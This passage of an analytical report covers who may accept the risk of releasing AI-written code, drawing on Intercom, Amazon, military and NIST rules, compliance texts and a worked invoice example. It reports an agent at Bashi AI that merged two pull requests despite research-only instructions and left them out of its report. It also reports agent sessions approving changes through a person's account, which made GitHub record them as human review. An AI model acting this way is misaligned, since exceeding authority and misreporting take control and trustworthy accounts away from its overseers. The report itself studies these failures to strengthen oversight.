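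Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code and 5.39% of human-written backend code, with a similar gap for frontend code. These figures compare code by who wrote it, while the question here is who approved it. Engineers may also keep the hardest work for themselves, particularly when agents handle nearly everything else. Intercom's downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled, but this happened during a wider drive to improve productivity, so automatic approval may have had little to do with it.

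Intercom also aims to have AI approve more than half of its pull requests. It says the purpose is to remove a bottleneck that pushes people into careless approval. That is a fair reason to start, but a target for the approval rate encourages a team to loosen the conditions whenever progress stalls. A target for the number of harmful changes that get through would be safer. DX, which later covered Intercom's use of AI, reports that automatic approvals are still growing.

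### The sign-off reported at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon seemed to go the other way. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to its article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell told junior and mid-level engineers in the note to get a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described this as a new requirement on top of Amazon's usual code review.

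In its published reply, Amazon says it is "false" that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

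Internal documents complicate this account. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) reports that an early version of a document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference beforehand. Treadwell also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. He may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or the newspaper and the company may define a requirement differently. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon required the sign-off, so the claim is best treated as disputed. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless repeats it as fact and recommends similar reviews to other companies.

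A different measure may explain part of the confusion. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of Amazon's most important systems. Engineers working on them must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If that report is right, the stricter rule depends on which system a change affects, and Amazon could have it without any special requirement for engineers who use AI.

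Such a rule is also easier to enforce than a sign-off for AI-assisted work. A gate can detect which system a change affects, but it usually can't detect whether the author took advice from a chatbot. In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer acted on advice from an AI tool, so a sign-off that covered only AI-written code would not have applied.

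## Who may accept the risk, and which risks a team may not accept

Suppose the engineer in the invented example wants to release the invoice fix to all 40,000 customers on Friday afternoon. Someone must accept the risk in writing. She could sign herself, or ask another engineer, her manager or the head of billing to sign. They would weigh the decision differently and have different means of responding if the release went wrong.

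Whoever signs for the risk should be someone who would have to deal with the consequences. If invoices go missing, the head of billing has to explain the shortfall and face angry customers, so he has a reason to ask what happens when the mail provider fails. An engineer on another team would lose nothing, and might sign as a favour to a colleague.

The person who signs also needs authority over the affected system, because managing the risk responsibly may mean limiting the release, paying for another check, pausing the service or calling someone in on a weekend.

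The change's author shouldn't sign, even if she meets both conditions, because she already believes the change works and wants to finish it. The same applies to the person who prompted an agent. In the invoice example, the engineer supplied the mistaken idea of what "sent" means, so her signature would only confirm her own assumption.

An AI agent shouldn't sign either, because the company can't hold it to account and it has no job or money to lose. Agents also sometimes exceed their authority. Manji describes an agent at Bashi AI that started work in August 2026 with explicit instructions to do research, report back and take no action. It merged two pull requests and didn't mention them in its report.

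Agents can still gather evidence for the signatory, and they can approve changes under a policy, but the person who accepted the policy is responsible for the risk of those changes. If a manager lets an AI reviewer approve changes rated low-risk, she has accepted the risk of every change it approves, including those she never sees.

### How authority rises with severity

In the US military, the greater the risk, the more senior the person who accepts it. The military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), assigns a possible accident a risk level based on its severity and probability. *Engineering of Defense Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2020) names the officials who may accept each level. The current revision of the standard is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

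The table covers accidents that are likely to happen sometime in the life of a system, so that only severity varies.

| Worst plausible result | Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, or a loss of $10 million or more | High | The top acquisition executive of the service or the department | Yes |
| Permanent partial disability, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
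| An injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Medium | The program manager | No |
| A lesser injury, or a loss under $100,000 | Low | The program manager | No |

Someone with the right authority must accept the risk before it exposes people, equipment or the environment to harm. If the risk later proves greater than expected, someone must accept it again at its new level.

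A company can copy this ladder, but it should choose its own dollar amounts and start the top band no higher than the smallest loss it couldn't survive. The invented company's $2 million deletion would bankrupt it, but falls in the military's second-highest band.

For software, *MIL-STD-882E* combines severity with the amount of control the software has over hardware, instead of with probability, and the result determines how much checking the software needs. If a program could kill someone and nobody would have a chance to intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. The standard doesn't use probability here because the chance that a single software function will fail is hard to estimate and past data are a poor guide to it. That is also a reason to be cautious about the 2% that the engineer used to calculate the value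 of review.

If any of the required checks are missing, the program manager must treat the gap as a high risk, even if nobody has found a fault. The manager must then record a decision either to pay for the missing checks or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that an acquisition executive can decide whether to accept the risk. The program manager can't accept it because, under the instruction, only an acquisition executive may accept a high risk.

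This is the closest case in the standard to releasing an unreviewed change. It makes the missing check itself a risk, so a team can't treat the absence of known defects as evidence of safety. It also gives the decision to someone who can pay for the check.

Under the military rules, a sufficiently senior official can accept even a high risk. A company should continue to block high-rated changes until someone has reviewed them. A weapons program may face a hazard that further work would not remove, but a company can usually find someone to read a diff within a few days. An executive would still have to accept any risk that remained after the review.

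### Whether the signatory can delegate

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* when deciding whether a computer system may operate. One senior manager, the authorizing official, decides whether the risk is acceptable. An agency can give this role to someone below its head, and a representative can help the official work out how to respond to a risk, but accepting the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization".

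Several other people advise the official. The system's owner assembles the evidence. According to NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), the agency's senior security officer gives an opinion on whether the risk is acceptable. If the system handles personal data, a privacy official reviews the evidence before the decision. A separate risk executive considers the combined risk from all the agency's systems, which the official responsible for a single system could easily miss.

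The ban on delegation prevents decisions from falling to whoever is at work. If the head of billing could hand his authority to any engineer on the invoice team, the author of a fix might end up accepting its risk. Since the head of billing may be unavailable when a decision is needed, the company should appoint a deputy in advance, with the same authority and the same responsibility for the result. If neither is available, the change should wait.

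NIST applies this rule to whole systems, so it doesn't require a senior official to sign every pull request. Its ongoing authorization process is closer to an automatic approval policy. At set intervals, the official reviews continuous monitoring data and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. An event that pushes the risk above the accepted level can trigger a new authorization. The official remains accountable between reviews, and a manager who accepts an automatic approval policy should be accountable for it in the same way.

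### The US government's waivers for high-impact AI

US agencies also have a procedure for skipping safeguards on high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, set out the procedure in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The safeguards are minimum practices that agencies must otherwise follow, including testing before deployment, an assessment of likely effects, and human oversight.

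The memorandum concerns AI that agencies use, rather than code that AI writes, but it addresses the same question of who may skip a required check. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its context, then find in writing that following the practice would do one of two things:

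- increase the overall risk to safety or rights
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations

The agency must keep a central list of its waivers, report each one to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

These grounds are narrower than the ones software teams often use. A busy reviewer or a missed deadline wouldn't be enough. The Friday release of the invoice fix probably wouldn't qualify either, since another weekend of duplicates would cost only $200. The company would have a better case in the Saturday emergency, with a new duplicate going out every ten minutes.

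Reporting to OMB is also worth copying. A team that grants itself a waiver every week may consider each one exceptional, but someone who sees every team's waivers can tell which team has stopped doing reviews.

A weakness of the procedure is that the chief AI officer, who can waive a safeguard, is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI and so has a reason to waive it. The officer must coordinate with colleagues but doesn't need their consent. The military handles this problem better for serious and high risks. *MIL-STD-882E* requires the agreement of a user representative at the same level as the official who accepts the risk, so that official can't simply overrule a subordinate.

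### Requirements that a signature cannot waive

No manager can waive a rule set outside the company. Some of these rules require a second person to review or approve a change. Others require evidence that the company controls its changes but do not specify how it must do so.

Four texts cover many of the companies that face such rules. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies through their contracts for handling card payments. EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds detail to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the reliability of financial firms' technology. The act is also known as DORA but is unrelated to Google's research programme of that name. Many technology companies undergo a SOC 2 audit because their customers ask for it, and its criterion CC8.1 covers changes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act governs financial reporting by companies listed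 in the United States.

| Requirement | What it demands | Does it require a second person? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | If people review code manually, the reviewer must be someone other than the author who knows secure coding and review techniques. Management must approve the code before release. | Yes, where the review is manual |
| Article 17 of Regulation 2024/1774 | The functions that approve a change must be independent of those that request and implement it. | Yes, for approval |
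| SOC 2 CC8.1 | The company must authorise, test, approve and document its changes. | The company chooses the method |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 404 | Executives must certify financial reports and assess the controls behind them. | The company chooses the method |

The PCI DSS rule applies only if the company reviews code manually. A company that relies on automated review avoids this rule, but PCI DSS still requires it to review custom software before release and to get documented approval for changes to live systems. The wording doesn't settle whether a language model that reads a diff counts as a manual reviewer or an automated tool.

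Article 17 separates approving a change from requesting and making it, but doesn't require the approver to read the code. At a bank covered by the regulation, an engineer who asked an agent for a fix couldn't also approve it. A manager from an independent function could approve it after reading a summary, which would satisfy the separation of duties but leave the change unverified. The article also requires firms to have procedures for assessing and approving emergency changes after they go live.

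SOC 2 gives companies more freedom. Manji reads CC8.1 as not requiring two-person review, and explains that Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence. But if a company tells its auditor that a second person approves every change, the auditor will test whether that happened, and a manager's signature won't make up for a missing approval. A company that wants to release some changes without review should describe that policy to its auditor as part of the control.

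Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't mention code review either. Companies usually control changes to financial systems because a faulty or dishonest edit could falsify the accounts. Adams and colleagues report that Meta excludes code for these systems from RADAR. The Act doesn't prescribe this, but it is a sensible precaution when senior executives must personally certify the results.

None of the four texts mentions AI-written changes. An agent's change therefore has to meet the same requirements as any other, and the company has to decide who counts as the author. The cautious reading is that both the agent and the person who prompted it are authors. A company should check its reading with its auditor, assessor or regulator before relying on automatic approval, because the company will bear the penalty if that reading is wrong.

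Outside these rules, the company can often decide for itself. People outside the company don't usually care whether two people review a change to an internal lunch menu, for example. But a contract can make a voluntary practice mandatory. A company that promises a customer it meets SLSA Level 4 needs two trusted people to agree to each change to the protected code, however small the risk.

### People who agreed to nothing

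A company can satisfy every outside rule and still expose people to a risk they never agreed to. In the invoice example, customers could bear $40,000 of a $55,000 loss, so the head of billing would be accepting a risk that falls mostly on other people.

A company can't ask its customers about every edit. Reviewed changes carry risks too, and customers benefit from quick repairs, such as a fix that stops duplicate invoices. These are reasonable grounds for accepting small risks whose effects the company can put right. They are weaker when some customers benefit and others are harmed. For example, the fix may spare one customer a duplicate invoice but prevent another from receiving a bill at all, and the second customer's account may then be suspended for not paying it.

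Some of the people at risk aren't customers. Hospitals chose to install CrowdStrike's software, but their patients had no say in that choice or in how CrowdStrike released its updates.

NIST tells authorizing officials to consider risks to individuals and other organisations as well as to their own agency, but this doesn't give those outsiders a say in the decision. The military comes closer to doing so with its users' representative. During a test, for instance, the representative is from the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk.

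A company could give a similar veto to its head of customer support. She works for the company, so she is an imperfect advocate for its customers, but she hears their complaints and doesn't have to meet the engineering team's deadlines. The company could also release unreviewed changes first to customers who volunteered for early versions, provided it tells them that nobody has independently reviewed the changes.

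These measures aren't enough for harms that the company can neither reverse nor compensate for. Nobody can retrieve leaked medical records once strangers have copied them. A manager can't justify accepting that risk on patients' behalf to save a few hours of review, even if the law would allow it.

### Whether the signatory could have refused

Signing can also be unfair to the signatory. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines how people take the blame for failures of systems they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person in this position absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

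One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame for not realising that a valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The "sent" mark in the hypothetical invoice database is misleading in the same way.

An engineer who signs for an agent's work could end up in the same position as the operators. A company can check by asking what would have happened if she had refused. If her manager would have gone to other engineers until one agreed, her refusal would have had no effect. If she had two minutes to consider a 900-line diff, or knew that refusing would count against her at her next performance review, she had little real choice. The company should hold a release by default when nobody signs, so that the engineer doesn't have to argue to stop it.

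The signatory also needs to be able to block a merge until their conditions are met. In October 2026, an engineer at Bashi AI approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a wrong figure that would otherwise pass as valid. Manji reports that GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and that both merged without the condition being met. If the figure had caused harm, the record would have shown that the engineer approved the changes, even though they had spotted the problem and asked for a fix.

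NIST lets a federal authorizing official refuse permission, shorten its duration, limit the number of users or require extra monitoring. An engineer who accepts a risk by clicking a button usually has none of these options.

Elish's argument moves responsibility to the people who had more control. This answers the objection that signatories could use the argument to escape responsibility by claiming limited control, as almost anyone in a large organisation can. If a manager lets agents produce 500 fixes a month and employs one person who can review them, she created the shortage of reviewers and should sign for its consequences, because she can slow the agents down or hire another reviewer. The engineer still answers for what she did control, such as whether she gave the manager an honest account of what remained unchecked.

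### Who signs for the invoice fix

In the invented invoice example, the head of billing should sign to accept the risk of the fix. He answers for missing invoices, he can pause the service or pay for another check, and he neither wrote nor requested the fix. Before he decides, the engineer should tell him that nobody has checked what happens when the mail provider fails.

If the fix goes to only 1% of customers, he doesn't need to consider it individually, because an automatic approval policy he has already accepted can cover it.

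If he is asked to approve release to everyone, he should first get the head of customer support to agree, because customers would bear most of the loss. The military would not require that agreement for a medium risk, but getting it would take only a short phone call. He should also order that nobody's account be suspended for an unpaid invoice until someone has compared the company's records with the mail provider's. This would take little work and would prevent the worst harm to customers, and the engineer couldn't order it herself.

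Suppose the company is privately owned, provides no financial services, leaves card payments to another business and has no SOC 2 audit. None of the four texts would then require a second person to approve the fix. But if the company had promised a large customer that two people check every change, the head of billing couldn't waive that promise. He would have to get the second check, ask the customer to agree to an exception, or keep the fix away from that customer's invoices.

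He may also refuse. In that case, or if neither he nor his deputy can be reached, the fix stays at 1% until the engineer's colleague returns on Monday.

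## Writing the acceptance record

If the head of billing in our invented example agrees to release the invoice fix to all 40,000 customers, someone has to write down what he agreed to. An acceptance record is the written account of the risk a person accepted, the reasons, the conditions and the end date. The engineer should draft it, because she knows most about the change, and he should read it before he decides. If she can't fill in a field, he needs to know that too.

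### Templates to borrow from

Most of the fields come from three existing kinds of document. The first is the risk register, an organisation's list of its known risks. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has a sample register with twelve columns, including a description, a likelihood, an impact, a response, a risk owner and a status. NIST wants each description to be a complete scenario that gives the source of uncertainty, the conditions that make harm possible, what it would affect and the likely result. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, but a storm surge that floods the data centre and damages its file servers is specific enough. The engineer could write that if the mail provider fails during a billing run, the fix may skip unsent invoices, and customers won't receive their bills. Writing this makes her think about how a bill could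 get lost, which may lead her to check when the service marks an invoice as sent.

Financial firms in the EU must also keep an inventory of accepted technology risks. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires a justification for each accepted risk and a review at least once a year. The review covers whether the risk has changed, which safeguards are now available, and whether the original reasons still hold. Firms must decide who may accept a risk that exceeds their tolerance. NIST describes acceptance only for risks within tolerance, so a record should show whether the accepted risk is within tolerance or exceeds it.

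A yearly review is much too slow for the invoice fix, which could lose bills every time the provider fails. Article 8 of the same regulation is a better model for a single change. It requires firms that test in live systems to identify each test clearly, give reasons for it, limit how long it lasts and get approval.

The third template is the architecture decision record, a short document in which a software team explains a major design choice. Michael Nygard, a software developer, proposed the format in 2011, with sections for context, decision, status and consequences. Later versions added the options the team considered. When a new decision replaces an old one, the team keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Acceptance records should work the same way. If the head of billing changes his conditions on Saturday, the engineer should add a dated entry and leave Friday's text unchanged,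 because someone may later need to know what the head of billing knew on Friday.

### The fields

| Field | What to write | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exact revision | The identifier of the saved version, and who will receive it | Keeps later edits outside the acceptance |
| The AI system's part | What the agent did, which model it used, who instructed it and what they asked for | Shows whose assumptions are in the code |
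| Checks run | Each check, with a link to its result | Lets readers confirm the result themselves |
| Checks omitted | What nobody has examined, and why | Describes the risk that the owner is accepting |
| Blast radius | The rating and the worst plausible result, including harm to customers | Shows whether this person had authority to accept it |
| Reason for not waiting | What delay would cost | Lets readers judge whether the release was worth the risk |
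| Options rejected | Each alternative, and why it lost | Saves the next person from repeating the discussion |
| Compensating controls | The safeguards that partly replace review, and who operates each | Gives each safeguard to someone |
| Rollback trigger | An event that anyone can observe, and what to do about it | Spares the person on call from having to decide alone |
| Risk owner | One named person | Shows whom to call |
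| Deferred review | A reviewer and a date | Stops the missing review from being forgotten |
| Expiry | When the acceptance ends, and what happens then | Prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent |

The exact revision matters because pull requests often change after someone approves them. Manji reports that in less than three weeks at Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled approvals on a quarter of pull requests because a later commit had changed the code. In 29 of the 106 cancellations, the commit only brought the branch up to date with the main code. An acceptance that names a pull request but not a revision could appear to cover code that the risk owner never considered.

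The engineer should copy her instructions to the agent into the record, or at least summarise them. A link to the session may stop working, since Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. In the invoice example, the instruction to skip everything marked "sent" is the best clue to what went wrong.

Each check in the record needs a link to the specific run that passed. On 1 October, a script at Bashi AI merged four pull requests after reading their overall status instead of the result of the required test. The change log listed all four as passing, but three had failed the test, and no test had started on the fourth when it was merged.

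People tend to leave out the checks they didn't do, though these are the reason for writing a record. For AI-assisted bug fixes, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the report to disclose if the assistant could not build or test the fix, or could not reproduce the bug. The rule exists because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

Compensating controls can include people's time. NIST describes a risk reserve, which is money or working hours that an organisation sets aside in case an accepted risk occurs. For the invoice fix, this could mean paying someone to be available on Sunday to resend bills.

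### A full record and a poor one

Here is a full record for the invoice fix, an invented example with invented names. Ana Ruiz is the engineer, Paul Marsh is the head of billing, and Dev Shah is the colleague who is away until Monday.

- **Revision:** Invoice service, commit 4e81c07, to all 40,000 customers from Friday 9 October 2026.
- **AI's part:** Agent (model 5.1) wrote the fix and its test. Ruiz told it to skip invoices marked "sent".
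- **Checks run:** Ruiz read the diff. Another vendor's model raised no objection. Test run 8812 passed.
- **Not checked:** Mail provider failure. Test system down until Monday.
- **Blast radius:** Medium. Customers may never get bills. Loss: $15,000, or $55,000 if we suspend accounts.
- **Why now:** Duplicates cost $200 a weekend.
- **Rejected:** Waiting for Shah; staying at 1%. Both prolong the duplicates.
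- **Safeguards:** Off switch. Ruiz compares our list with the provider's daily at 9 a.m. No suspensions.
- **Roll back if:** The provider fails or one bill is missing. Resend by hand.
- **Risk owner:** Marsh. Customer support agrees.
- **Review:** Shah, Monday 12 October.
- **Expires:** Monday, 6 p.m. Without Shah's approval, return to 1%.

And here is a poor one:

> Low risk, approved.

Suppose the mail provider fails at three on Sunday morning, and the engineer on call has never seen the fix. With the full record, she can turn the fix off, compare the two lists and start resending bills, and she knows to phone Marsh if she needs a decision. The poor record gives her no reason to connect the failure with Friday's release, so she may restart the service and do nothing more.

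The poor record would be little help on Monday either. It doesn't show who approved the fix, which revision they approved, or whether they knew that nobody had tested what happens if the provider fails. "Low" might refer to the chance of a fault or to the damage it would do. It might also be left over from the 1% release, when the fix did rate low. Because the approval has no end date, nothing prompts Shah to review the fix when he returns.

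Writing the full record can also improve the decision. Counting customers' losses would make it worth waiting for Shah, by Ruiz's earlier estimates and before any AI review. Pausing suspensions removes most of the harm to customers and brings the loss back to about $15,000, so Marsh can reasonably release the fix on Friday. Ruiz and Marsh might not have thought of the pause if the form had required only a rating.

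### Changes allowed by a standing policy

Nobody should write twelve fields for a change that a standing policy already allows. The policy's owner fills them in once, and software adds a short log entry for each change. For the invented company, the policy might read:

> **Policy INV-3, version 2.** Agent-written fixes to the invoice service may go to 1% of customers without individual approval if the tests pass, another vendor's model flags no problem and the gate rates the change low-risk. Only one fix may be in rollout at a time. After five fixes, an engineer must read them together. The expected loss, including customers' losses, is $220 a month for up to 20 fixes. Approvals stop if any bill goes missing. Paul Marsh accepted this policy on 1 October 2026, and it expires on 31 December 2026.

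A fault that would cost $55,000 across all customers would cost about $550 across 1% of them. If each fix has a 2% chance of such a fault, the expected loss is $11 per fix, or $220 for 20 fixes.

The log entry for Friday's first release could then be very short:

> This record, dated 9 October 2026 at 3:10 p.m., covers commit 4e81c07 under policy INV-3, version 2. Ruiz requested the change, and an agent running model 5.1 wrote it. Test run 8812 passed, and a second model raised no objection. The rating is low. The change was released to 400 customers. The count of unread fixes is 3 of 5.

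The record should include the policy's version number, which is easy to overlook. If Marsh later raises the limit from 1% to 5%, the company can use the version number to compare the two periods and see whether the looser rule let more faults through. The software should also log the changes it rejects. If a policy used to reject a third of changes and now rejects almost none, either the agents have improved or the checks have stopped working.

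Anthropic logs its automatic approvals and the reasons for them, and Clinton writes that every tool call and message between agents also goes into the company's central security log. The security team treats agents as a possible insider threat and raises alerts when they behave unexpectedly. The log helps investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but it doesn't replace the signed policy, because the agent's reasons for approving a change don't explain why a manager was willing to let the agent decide.

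The company should record a policy as a single entry in its risk register, however many changes the policy covers. NIST allows an organisation to leave very small risks out of the register if it applies the same threshold throughout. A policy that permits up to 20 risks of $11 each a month needs an entry, even though the individual risks don't.

### Labels for AI-written code

Many teams add a line to commits to disclose that an AI system helped write them. The Linux kernel's developers have argued publicly about these labels, and their rules separate who takes responsibility for a change from which tool produced it, a distinction companies often miss.

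According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the Linux kernel's policy on AI-generated code grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and was released with Linux 7.0. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, check the licences and take full responsibility.

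A separate "Assisted-by" line named the AI tool and its model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that "LLM" (large language model) replace both. He argued that naming products gave their makers free advertising and maintainers little information. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to drop the requirement, partly because many contributors ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, objected that he already found the label useful because he reviews a patch differently when he knows a model helped write it.

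Hildenbrand (2026) replied that he can't tell from the label how the contributor used a model, and that a missing label gives him no information. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested listing the uses, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would help reviewers, because a passing test is weaker evidence that the code is correct if a model wrote both the code and the test, as in the invoice example. A development copy of the Linux kernel documentation from August 2026 had a section on attribution, but a later copy doesn't, so the maintainers may have dropped the rule.

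Hildenbrand's point about missing labels fits Manji's data. Of 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, 229 had an explicit AI marker. Another 428 had no marker but came from the technical lead's account, which his agents used. Session transcripts were available for 342 of those, and they showed that an agent had opened 330. Counting only markers would put AI involvement at 29% of the pull requests, but the true figure was probably at least 84%.

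A company should therefore have its tools add the label automatically, and treat unlabelled code as code of unknown origin. It should also record the model version, whatever the kernel's developers decide, so that if it discovers that one version makes a particular mistake, it can find every change that version wrote. Free advertising isn't a concern in a private record. The company also needs to know which model wrote a change and which one reviewed it, because closely related models may miss the same faults.

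Teams must also decide how much AI help calls for a label. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies when a tool created a meaningful amount of the content. Its examples include a function that a chatbot wrote and a file that a coding assistant drafted and a person then cleaned up. Under the guidelines, contributors should also mention a tool that found the problem, even if a person wrote the fix.

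### Where to keep the record

| Place | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| The commit message | Stays with the code, and nobody can change it without leaving a trace | Can't include anything learned after the commit; managers rarely read it |
| The pull request | Sits beside the diff, the discussion and the test results | People can edit it; some configuration and data changes never have one |
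| A ticket in the team's task tracker | Managers can read it; it can have a due date and an assignee | Can lose its connection to the exact revision |
| A central register | Shows every open acceptance and who owns it | Goes out of date if people must update it by hand |

Even a commit message may not preserve the record, because someone can remove text from it before the code is merged. In the discussion of Brauner's patch, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted that at least one maintainer strips out AI labels before applying patches.

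Most teams should keep the full record in a ticket, because Marsh may not have access to the code and a ticket can remind Shah about Monday's review. The commit message should include the ticket's number so that an engineer investigating a fault can find the record from the code. Software can copy the owner, rating and expiry date into the central register. People shouldn't keep a second full copy, since someone will eventually update only one.

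This arrangement matches NIST's advice to keep the register short and link each entry to a more detailed record of the assumptions, the people involved and the schedule. Financial firms in the EU can use it too, because the European Commission lets them rely on existing documents. A bank therefore doesn't need a separate inventory if its tickets contain the required justifications and it can produce a complete list of them.

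### Who may read it later

Engineers will read the acceptance record more often than anyone else, usually during an incident or before changing the same code again. They need the revision, the unchecked cases and the rollback instructions near the top.

Auditors may choose 25 changes from the past year and ask for evidence that the company followed its own rules for each one. They look for missing dates and signatures, and for exceptions that stayed open after they expired. They may also ask for proof that a person made the decision, which the record alone can't provide. Some organisations have to report their exceptions without being asked, as US agencies must with waivers under M-25-21.

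A court may read the record after someone has been harmed. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and makes companies liable for defects in the updates they control. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the company was careless.

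The directive also requires the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which would be hard with thousands of unexplained log entries. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

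The directive probably wouldn't apply to the invoice fix. Under it, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use for work, but not for purely financial losses such as late fees. Customers might still sue for breach of contract. A company that makes software for insulin pumps or cars is much more exposed to claims under the directive. These can generally arise up to ten years after a product goes on sale, or up to 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. Such a company should keep its acceptance records for at least as long as claims can arise.

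### Whether candid records create liability

A manager may reasonably worry that an honest record will help someone sue the company. The invoice record shows that Marsh knew nobody had tested a provider failure, and that he released the fix anyway to avoid $200 of duplicates. If a customer accused the company of carelessness, her lawyer would want to show the court this record.

Under the Product Liability Directive, however, the record would do less harm than he might expect, because the claimant doesn't need to show carelessness. The record could still help her find the defect, but it would also show what the company did to limit the damage, and it might help the company prove that something else caused the loss.

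Leaving out the record doesn't remove the evidence either. Ruiz's messages to Marsh, the agent's transcript, the test results and the deployment log would all still exist, at least for a while. A lawyer could use them to show that the company released untested code, and the company would have nothing from that Friday to show that anyone had weighed the risk. The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence that a company has, so failing to write a record is not the same as withholding one. But a company without records will find it harder to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. Missing records also cause problems outside court, such as longer outages and engineers repeating a mistake because nobody wrote down the first one.

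A company is usually better off with the record, but it should be careful about what goes into it. Engineers should write down what they know and what they haven't checked, and leave out jokes, guesses about colleagues' motives and legal conclusions. For example, they should write "Nobody has tested a provider failure", which is useful to every reader, but not "This is probably negligent", which is a legal opinion from someone who isn't a lawyer. The company's lawyers should approve the template once, since having them approve every record would create another queue. If a release raises a real legal question, someone should ask the lawyers separately.

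If the written reason for a release looks indefensible, the company should reconsider the release before rewording the reason. It would be hard to explain to customers why the company exposed them to $40,000 of losses to save $200. Pausing suspensions protects customers and makes the release much easier to explain.

A detailed record can do more harm than a vague one if nobody follows it. If bills go missing and Ruiz never made her morning comparison, the record proves that the company knew what precaution to take and didn't take it. She should list only safeguards that someone has agreed to operate. The return to 1% on Monday evening should happen automatically, so that nobody has to remember it.

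## Proving who made the decision

In the invented invoice example, the acceptance record names Paul Marsh as the risk owner, and the ticket shows that his account approved the release on Friday afternoon. Suppose Marsh also has an agent that handles routine tickets through his login. The ticket would look the same whether he read the record and clicked the button himself, he agreed on the phone and asked the agent to enter his approval, or the agent approved the ticket on its own while clearing his queue.

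An account shows whose permissions someone used, which was a fair guide to who had acted while people mostly logged in as themselves. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for exchanging access credentials, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. With delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, so a log can show that an agent acted for Marsh. With impersonation, the acting party is "indistinguishable from" the person whose rights it uses. An agent that works through Marsh's login is impersonating him in this technical sense, even if he gave it the login and told it exactly what to do.

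### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Manji measured how impersonation affects a review rule by examining all 786 pull requests that merged into Bashi AI's product repository in the twelve weeks from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Bashi AI, whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers, has an engineering team of Manji and two engineers. It planned to show its SOC 2 auditor that a second account had approved each change. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account, and no agent had an account of its own. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges.

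The review rule was continuously in force on the main branch from 3 October. By 16 October, 263 pull requests had merged there, excluding a bot's routine package updates. Every one had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

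| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with a marker showing AI involvement | 57 |
| Manji's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with no marker | 14 |

In the 57 cases, an agent helped build the change and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows one person checking another's work.

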